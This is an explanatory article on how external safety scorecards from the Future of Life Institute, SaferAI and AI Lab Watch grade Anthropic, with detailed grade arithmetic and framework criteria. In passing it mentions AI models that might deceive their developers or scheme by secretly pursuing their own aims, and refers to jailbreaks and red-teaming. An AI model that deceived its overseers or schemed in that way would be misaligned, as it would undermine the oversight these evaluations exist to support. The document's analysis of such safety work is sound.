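# How External Safety Scorecards Rate Anthropic

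## What are the safety scorecards, and what do they grade?

AI safety scorecards publicly rate how well the companies that build the most advanced AI systems manage the dangers of those systems. Several groups and individuals outside the industry have published them since 2023. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, usually ranks first, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives it an overall grade of C+.

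### Anthropic and its scaling policy

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is also a very large business, with an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #86* (2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The day before the sale, the Center released a statement on the risks of Anthropic's work, which more than 1,000 people have now signed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company had made progress toward its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

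Much of what outsiders grade goes back to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. The RSP set out how the company would handle catastrophic risks from its models as they became more capable. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy did not cover misinformation, bias and similar harms, which the company said it worked on separately.

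The RSP's central device was the AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic modelled these levels loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for the handling of dangerous biological materials. Each ASL pairs a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards that a model of that capability requires:

- **ASL-1** is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
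- **ASL-2** is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, here. Such a model might supply information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use.
- **ASL-3** is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. A model also qualifies if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to replicate itself without human help.

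For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised not to release such a model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model behave harmfully, had found no risk of catastrophe. It left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to work out how to test for it before training any ASL-3 model.

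The pause commitment gave the levels their force. Anthropic would test models during training for warning signs of the next level. If it could build more capable models before it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would stop scaling up or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

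### Why outsiders grade developers

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and 11 others have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all of them cover safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, but only nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

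Many of these frameworks fulfil a promise that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. "In the extreme", a company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

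The commitments are voluntary and include no inspections or penalties. Signatories may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including the French developer Mistral. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who welcomed the Seoul agreement, said at the time that regulation would have to accompany it.

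Some regulation now relies on safety frameworks too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

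None of this gives the public an independent check on whether a company is careful, because outsiders have to work mostly from what the companies choose to release. The Future of Life Institute admits that this limits its own Index. Its staff often cannot tell a company that does little from one that merely publishes little, and they have to assume official reports are truthful.

The graders still think grading companies is useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a specific commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment impractical. They also expect companies to respond to bad publicity, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Siméon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, said the ratings "fill a hole" until governments do such assessments themselves, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk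 Management, Study Finds* (2024). Bengio endorsed those ratings, arguing that companies should not "grade their own homework".

### Who the assessors are

An early attempt came in autumn 2023, after the British government had published 42 recommended safety practices and six leading AI companies had released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) compared the policies with the recommendations in a rapid review and found that the companies fell short of them. Zach Stein-Perlman, a member of that team, later built an ongoing scorecard.

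Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard, under the name AI Lab Watch, on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He worries that powerful future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he listed actions that would make one less likely and checked which companies take them. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its scores don't cover later events.

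SaferAI, based in France, released its first ratings in October 2024, covering six companies. Its main funders then were Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Campos wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk and looked for it in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety. He told Chow that those industries deal with very different things but manage risk on similar principles. The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which scores twelve safety frameworks, is the fullest statement of SaferAI's approach.

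The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published the first AI Safety Index in late 2024, which also covered six companies, and has published three more editions since. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine. FLI's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The panel for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024) included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Russell has remained on it. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told TIME, as quoted by the Longterm Wiki, that he wanted people to see easily which companies were "walking the walk".

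FLI also campaigns. When the July 2026 edition came out, Tegmark accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI also draws on the work of the other two assessors. Its Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. The Index also uses Stein-Perlman's list of companies' published safety research. So when the scorecards agree about a company, their ratings are partly based on the same evidence.

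### Promises, practices and models

Safety scorecards vary in what they grade, which can be a company's written commitments, its observed practices or the behaviour of its models. For example, if the danger is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, an assessor can check whether the company's framework promises to add safeguards once a model gives significant help. The assessor can also check whether the company measures that help, for instance with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Or the assessor can test whether the released model refuses dangerous requests. A good mark for one of these does not guarantee a good mark for the others.

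Companies do break written commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A company may also follow a safety practice that its framework does not mention. In 2022, Anthropic described a practice of open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has listed yet. If a later framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot know whether it continued or was a single experiment.

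SaferAI gives credit only for what is in a company's framework. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers. It narrowed the scope partly because a framework is a formal commitment to continuing work, and partly because large companies publish more and might score better for that reason alone. As a result, SaferAI may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, and overrate one that doesn't follow through on a well-written framework.

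FLI's panel grades all three kinds of thing, in separate domains. It judges published policies under "Safety Frameworks" and tests that companies have carried out under "Risk Assessment", where stated commitments do not count. "Current Harms" rests largely on how models perform on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that measure qualities such as resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure. FLI has also added a company's safety incidents and military work to that domain. The other three domains cover both what companies say and what they do. For example, reviewers grading governance consider a company's whistleblowing policy and its record with whistleblowers.

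Stein-Perlman's categories mostly concern practices: testing for dangerous capabilities, publishing safety research, preparing for models that might deceive their developers, and protecting model weights from theft.

| Scorecard | Assessor | What it grades | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Written commitments, practices and model behaviour | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of companies |
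| SaferAI ratings (2025 study) | Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments | The text of each safety framework |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Mainly practices | Public information up to September 2025 |

A company's rank can depend on what a scorecard grades. SaferAI placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer written commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind finished ahead of Meta on AI Lab Watch and in the Index, which also count research and published test results.

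### Ranks and grades

A rank shows only how a company compares with its competitors. A company can rise because it improved or because a rival got worse, and even the top company can be far from safe. A grade against an absolute standard measures how close a company comes to a fixed idea of good practice, regardless of what its competitors do. In the July 2026 Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its grade improved only from D to D+. One of the companies it overtook, xAI, had dropped to an F.

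All three assessors grade companies on an absolute scale, and the rankings in headlines come from comparing those grades. Anthropic can therefore come first with a C+. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point about the company in general in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an essay on his AI blog, where he says it can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

The meaning of an absolute mark depends on the standard behind it, and the three scorecards use different standards. FLI gives its reviewers grading scales that describe levels of performance, and lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Stein-Perlman measures companies against his own list of what they ought to do, with weights that he calls "largely judgment calls". Full marks from SaferAI would require risk management like that in nuclear power or aviation, which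 took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% in their study therefore cannot be converted into a letter grade and compared with its C+ from FLI.

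## What grades has Anthropic received in the AI Safety Index?

Anthropic received a C in the first edition of the AI Safety Index, in December 2024, and a C+ in each of the three editions since. It ranked first in all four. The grades are based on numerical scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. Anthropic's scores were, in order, 2.13, 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66.

### How FLI produces a grade

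For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chose nine companies. They looked mainly for developers with models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters that companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing policies, their financial ties to outside testers and how they use new models internally. Anthropic answered, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI. The staff also collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, so Anthropic's current grades describe the company as it was six months ago.

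The staff then sorted this evidence into 37 indicators, which belong to six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators) includes human uplift trials, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.
- **Current Harms** (9) covers benchmark results, user privacy, the watermarking of AI-generated content, safety incidents and military work.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4) covers how a company's published framework identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so.
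- **Existential Safety** (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability** (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (10) covers openness about models and risks, voluntary commitments, and lobbying on AI safety laws. One indicator is whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

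Seven outside experts received grading sheets that set out what is known about each company on each indicator. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws such as SB 53. FLI offers these as background and does not treat compliance with them as a pass mark.

Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using a written scale to give every company a letter from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gives an example scale for risk assessment. A company earns a C for a serious effort "with notable limitations". A B requires very rigorous assessment in every area of risk, with some external assurance. For an A, a company must understand all the risks of its systems in detail, including how likely they are, and have outsiders verify this.

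Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, so one might grade mostly on uplift trials and another on outside testing.

FLI turns the letters into numbers using the American grade-point system. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7 and a C+ 2.3. The scale continues in the same way down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' numbers is the company's score for the domain. Suppose that five reviewers gave a company B, B-, C+, C+ and C for risk assessment. Its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 5 = 2.46, which is a C+. (The example has to be invented, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.)

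The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth regardless of how many indicators it has. For example, the ten indicators on information sharing together count as much as the four on safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's grades in all four editions

The table gives Anthropic's letter grades, with scores in brackets where FLI published them. For the July 2026 edition, FLI published the domain grades only as letters.

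| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **C (2.13)** | **C+ (2.64)** | **C+ (2.67)** | **C+ (2.66)** |
| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.50) | B (3.18) | C+ |
| Current Harms | B- (2.83) | B- (2.80) | C+ (2.43) | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.67) | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| Existential Safety | D+ (1.57) | D (1.00) | D (1.22) | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | C+ (2.42) | A- (3.70) | B- (2.82) | B |
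| Information Sharing | D+ (1.63) | A- (3.70) | A- (3.74) | B+ |
| Runner-up | Google DeepMind (1.55) | OpenAI (2.10) | OpenAI (2.31) | OpenAI (2.28) |
| Anthropic's lead | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Anthropic has usually led both overall and in most domains. It had the best score in all six domains in December 2025 and in five in each of the other editions. The exceptions were transparency in 2024, when xAI and Zhipu AI scored higher; Current Harms in July 2025, when OpenAI scored 3.0 to Anthropic's 2.8; and Risk Assessment in July 2026, when OpenAI moved ahead.

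FLI aims to publish the Index twice a year and released December editions in both 2024 and 2025. It had not released a December 2026 edition by December 6, so the July grades are still current.

### How the scores become letters

Anthropic gets a C+ (2.3) for its score of 2.66, even though that score is much closer to a B- (2.7). FLI appears to round down to the nearest letter grade.

The domain scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) fit this rule. Anthropic's 2.65 for safety frameworks earned a C+, 0.05 short of a B-, and Google DeepMind's 2.28 for information sharing earned a C, 0.02 short of a C+.

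Anthropic missed a B- by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.04 in the last three editions. It would have received a B- each time if FLI rounded to the nearest letter grade. FLI remarked in all three editions that no company scored above a C+, but that is true only because FLI rounds down. The difference between a C+ and a B- means little here, since the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic would be the same either way.

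A small change in one domain would also have closed the gap. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so Anthropic needed about 0.24 more points in a single domain (6 × 0.04). In December 2025, FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. If a domain had three reviewers and one of them raised a grade by a full letter, such as from a C to a B, the domain score would have risen by 0.33 and Anthropic's overall score from 2.66 to about 2.72.

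Rounding down also explains why the domain letters do not seem to add up. Anthropic's letters for July 2026 are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converting them back into numbers gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 less than the published 2.66. The reason is that a domain score of, say, 2.85 becomes a B-, and converting the B- back gives only 2.7. FLI averages the scores before it rounds, so nothing is lost in the overall figure. The effect was larger in 2024. Anthropic's letters from that year average 1.87, which would be a C-, while its actual score of 2.13 is a C.

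The July 2026 edition gives OpenAI two different grades for its score of 2.28, which matters when comparing it with Anthropic. The scorecard lists a C, but the text of the results section lists a C+. The C must be right, since a C+ starts at 2.3. The scorecard also marks OpenAI as having dropped from a C+ in the previous edition, and Axios reported a C.

That drop also results from rounding. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, but crossed a grade boundary. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had the same letter grade in December 2025 and different ones in July 2026, although the gap between their scores had barely changed.

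### What moved between editions

Anthropic's overall score has had only one large change, a rise from 2.13 to 2.64 between the first two editions. Higher scores in governance and information sharing account for all of the rise, since the combined score of the other four domains fell slightly.

Much of the gain in information sharing probably came from a change in what FLI measured. In 2024 the domain, then called Transparency & Communication, covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk, the transparency of safety evaluations and a transparency index from Stanford University. FLI also lowered the grade by one step for companies that did not engage with that year's 85-question survey. Anthropic had only pointed FLI to documents that were already public.

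The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) cut the total number of indicators from 42 to 33 and rebuilt this domain. It now gave credit for publishing system prompts, which only Anthropic and xAI did, and for publishing a description of how a model is meant to behave. It also dropped the survey penalty and made answering the survey one of the domain's six indicators.

Anthropic's score in the domain rose by 2.07 points, OpenAI's by 2.12 and Google DeepMind's by 1.87. Three rival companies are unlikely to have all become so much more open, by such similar amounts, in seven months.

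The rise in governance, from 2.42 to 3.70, was more specific to Anthropic, since OpenAI gained only 0.27 and Google DeepMind's score fell. But this domain had changed too, because FLI had moved lobbying into it, and FLI reported that the reviewers gave lobbying significant weight. The reviewers credited Anthropic for partly endorsing SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, and for opposing a federal ban on state AI rules. They marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety laws.

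In the next edition, FLI moved lobbying from governance back to information sharing. Anthropic's governance score then fell from 3.70 (A-) to 2.82 (B-). The score also fell for xAI, whose chief executive the reviewers had praised for supporting SB 1047, but rose for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is what one would expect if moving the indicator caused much of the change, so Anthropic's lower grade is weak evidence that its governance got worse. OpenAI had another reason to gain, since it had just finished a restructuring that one reviewer called "far better than expected".

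The fall in Anthropic's Current Harms score in the same edition, from 2.80 to 2.43, has a clearer cause. Anthropic had been the only company in the Index that did not train its models on users' conversations by default. It changed that policy in August 2025, and FLI names the change as one reason for the lower score. The domain also became harder for other companies. FLI had replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and OpenAI's score fell from 3.0 to 1.77.

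Anthropic's Risk Assessment score rose from 2.50 to 3.18 in December 2025, even though the company had run a human uplift trial for the previous edition but not on its newest model. In July 2026 its grade was back at a C+. OpenAI's grade also rose and then fell, from a C to a B to a C+. Because the two grades moved together, the graders may have changed more than the companies did. The panel grew from six members to eight in December 2025, then two of the eight left and one new member joined. Only four people have served on all four panels: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur.

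OpenAI overtook Anthropic in this domain in July 2026. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, and FLI also credits its varied work with outside testers. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research unaided and whether it schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. Both companies have a C+ in the domain, as does Google DeepMind, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4 points, which makes a difference of less than 0.07 in the overall score.

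Safety Frameworks is the only domain in which Anthropic has improved in every edition, from a D+ to a C, a C+ and then a B-. The latest gain could have been as small as 0.05 points and was at most about 0.35, because Anthropic already had a 2.65 in December 2025 and a B- starts at 2.7. Its grade rose even though reviewers for the latest edition criticised it for dropping its pause commitment.

One can work out similar ranges for the other domains in July 2026:

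- Risk Assessment fell by at least 0.48, since Anthropic went from 3.18 to something below 2.7.
- Information Sharing fell by between 0.04 and 0.44. The move from an A- to a B+ could therefore mean almost nothing.
- Governance rose by between 0.18 and 0.48.
- Current Harms rose by between 0.27 and 0.57, despite new indicators on safety incidents and military work, and despite the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic's military contracts.
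- Existential Safety rose by between 0.08 and 0.48. It is still a D+, the grade Anthropic had in 2024, and the company has never done better than that.

Scores rose in four domains and fell in two, and the changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by 0.01. Scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 are too close together to show any trend in Anthropic's overall safety. If five reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer changing a C+ to a C lowers a company's overall score by 0.01.

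### The lead over OpenAI

In 2024 Google DeepMind came second, 0.58 points behind Anthropic, and OpenAI came third, 0.81 points behind. OpenAI has been second ever since. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.54 points in July 2025, 0.36 in December 2025 and 0.38 in July 2026. The current lead is about the difference between a C+ and a B-. Anthropic's lead over fourth-placed Meta is much larger, at 1.34 points.

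Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in July 2025 came from governance, where Anthropic scored 3.7 and OpenAI 1.7. That 2.0-point gap added 0.33 to Anthropic's overall lead. Five months later the governance gap was only 0.28, which added about 0.05. This change alone would have cut Anthropic's lead by almost 0.29, but the lead fell by less, mainly because OpenAI's score for Current Harms dropped sharply.

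Most of the narrowing in Anthropic's lead over OpenAI came from governance, where FLI had just stopped counting lobbying, an indicator that had helped Anthropic and hurt OpenAI. In Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the three domains closest to catastrophic risk, OpenAI's gains on Anthropic added up to only about 0.05 points of the overall score. The narrower lead therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had been catching up across the board.

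By December 2025, nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI came from Information Sharing, where it was ahead by 0.74, and Current Harms, where it was ahead by 0.66. The companies were only 0.10 apart on Safety Frameworks and 0.18 apart on Risk Assessment. In July 2026, the widest gap was again in governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. Their letter grades matched in Risk Assessment and Existential Safety.

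## How did SaferAI score Anthropic's written safety policy?

SaferAI gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 34%, the best score of the twelve safety frameworks it assessed. OpenAI's framework came second with 33%, and the one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The 34% applies to version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic published in May 2025. Stelling and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026, but they stopped assessing frameworks before version 3.0 came out in February 2026. They also excluded the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, because the RSP was more comprehensive.

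### How SaferAI marks a framework

SaferAI uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. It had already rated companies on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

In those industries, a company starts by setting a risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept. One of SaferAI's examples is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Nobody can measure that directly before releasing an AI model, so the company sets a capability threshold on something it can measure, such as the model's score on a test of hacking ability. It then sets a matching safeguard threshold, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) succeed.

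The company also needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how its AI could lead to harm. The risk model should show why a system that has reached the capability threshold stays within the risk tolerance once the safeguards are in place. If the company cannot meet the safeguard threshold, it should pause.

The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling.
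- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers the risk tolerance, the paired thresholds and the commitment to pause.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves, and the testing of both models and safeguards over time.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

A framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion:

| Mark | What it means |
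|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some evidence of planning, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues justify this because a framework should, in their view, let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, which is difficult if the company has kept its options open. On security, Anthropic scored only 25% for outside verification because it wrote that it "expect[s]" its audits to include independent checks but did not commit to them.

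For some criteria, a company can earn a score in either of two ways, and SaferAI counts the higher result. For security measures, Anthropic received 50% for describing the measures (weighted 60%) and 25% for evidence that they are good enough (weighted 40%), which gives an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%. The alternative was outside verification, where Anthropic scored 25%, so SaferAI used the 40%.

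One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. For each score, the study gives the scorers' reasoning, quotations from the framework and usually a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored 100% on only one criterion, which covers how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. Under its three-part checklist, a company should test at fixed intervals of time, test after a set amount of progress in training, and explain why it chose those intervals. In the RSP, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one it had assessed this way, and also after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The scorers gave Anthropic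 full marks because it "clearly specifies evaluation frequency" in both ways and no other company did.

Full marks seem generous, though. The scorers don't discuss whether Anthropic explained its choice of intervals, which is the third item on their checklist. They also quote a passage showing that Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six.

### How the marks add up to 34%

SaferAI takes a weighted average of the marks within each dimension. Each dimension then counts for a quarter of the overall score.

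| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 | Anthropic's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 2nd |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | Joint 3rd |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 1st |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 1st |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **18%** | **1st** |

The totals for the two leading companies are

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 137 / 4 = 34.25

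OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 133 / 4 = 33.25.

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. Its 14-point advantage there is worth 3.5 points overall, while OpenAI is 2.5 points ahead on the other three dimensions combined.

A single criterion can also matter a lot when two companies are this close. The frequency of testing makes up 25% of the marks for monitoring capabilities, which make up 40% of the marks for monitoring in general, which make up half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. Its weight is therefore

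0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125,

or 1.25 points out of 100. Anthropic got all of those points and OpenAI got none, so this one criterion is worth more than the gap between them.

### Testing and disclosure

Anthropic did well on risk treatment mainly because of its promises about testing. It scored 51% on the monitoring half of that dimension and 32% on the safeguards half.

Anthropic's policy did well on elicitation, as it did on the frequency of tests. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do. If testers don't try as hard as a real attacker would, they can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to test versions of its models without safety training, since attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. It also promised to allow for the fine-tuning, extra software and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. SaferAI gave it 75% because it also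 wanted figures, such as how much computing power Anthropic would use for fine-tuning. OpenAI got 90% for describing its methods in more detail.

Anthropic got 90% for sharing its test results. It promised to publish summaries, to give staff redacted versions of the reports, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. But it scored 0% on whether outside testers can write up their findings without interference, as did the other eleven companies.

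Some of Anthropic's marks for outside involvement look lenient. SaferAI wants independent experts to repeat a company's capability tests or run the tests themselves. Anthropic promised only to publish key materials and ask outside experts for input, and the scorers noted that it had not committed to having anyone reproduce its results. It still received 50%, the highest mark of any company.

### Governance

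Anthropic's 49% for governance was the highest score any company got in any dimension. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came second with 38%.

Anthropic's marks in this dimension are very uneven:

| Practice | Anthropic | Best other company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive responsible for risk management | 75% | 25% (Cohere and others) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
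| Review by outside auditors | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Risk committee within management | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Central risk team | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |

The executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure Anthropic designs and carries out the RSP properly. The officer approves decisions to train or release models and checks whether the policy gets enough resources.

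Anthropic did not score higher because these duties combine two roles that other industries separate. Banks, for example, have a first line of managers, who take risks and are responsible for them, and a second line of staff, who advise and challenge the managers. An officer who approves a release may find it harder to question it afterwards. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belonged to.

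The oversight body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's board. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to consult the trust about changes to the RSP. It also had to send the trust its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. SaferAI weights this criterion at 2.5 points, and the trust alone added almost 1.9 points to Anthropic's total. Ten of the other eleven companies scored zero on this criterion.

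SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for outside review, which is high for a review that would not judge whether the company's decisions were right. Anthropic promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewers could confirm, for instance, that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the right people, but not that the report's conclusions were sound.

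Anthropic's best governance marks were two scores of 90%, for sharing information with other companies and governments and for protecting employees who raise concerns. Staff could report violations of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to set up a way for complaints about the officer to reach the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

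It also got 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model. Staff write a report and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination". The two share their decision with the board and the trust before the release.

This process gives two people a lot of power. OpenAI has a standing Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic promised to ask colleagues and outside experts for feedback, but in some cases only to improve its methods later. For "high-stakes issues", it wrote that the chief executive and the officer would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding. Version 2.2 did more to keep others informed about decisions than to let them stop one. SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for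 having people who can challenge management.

### Risk tolerance and thresholds

Anthropic's lowest score in any dimension was 21%, for risk analysis and evaluation, mainly because it barely stated a risk tolerance. It scored 7% on the risk tolerance criteria, earning about 0.6 of the 8.75 points they contribute to the total.

The easiest of these criteria requires a company to describe in words the most risk it will accept in each area, and a scenario is enough. The scorers found that Anthropic had promised to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but objected that "no qualitative definition is given of these acceptable levels". They gave it 25% rather than 0% because its capability thresholds imply some tolerance. For example, the RSP requires stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological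 or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But this threshold describes what a model can do, and does not specify how likely an attack may become before Anthropic considers the risk too high.

Anthropic got 0% on all the other criteria for risk tolerance. It gave no probabilities, did not consult regulators or the public about what risk to accept, and did not compare its standards with those of other industries. No company did well here. Meta scored highest, at 22%, largely because it listed specific outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from AI-assisted fraud.

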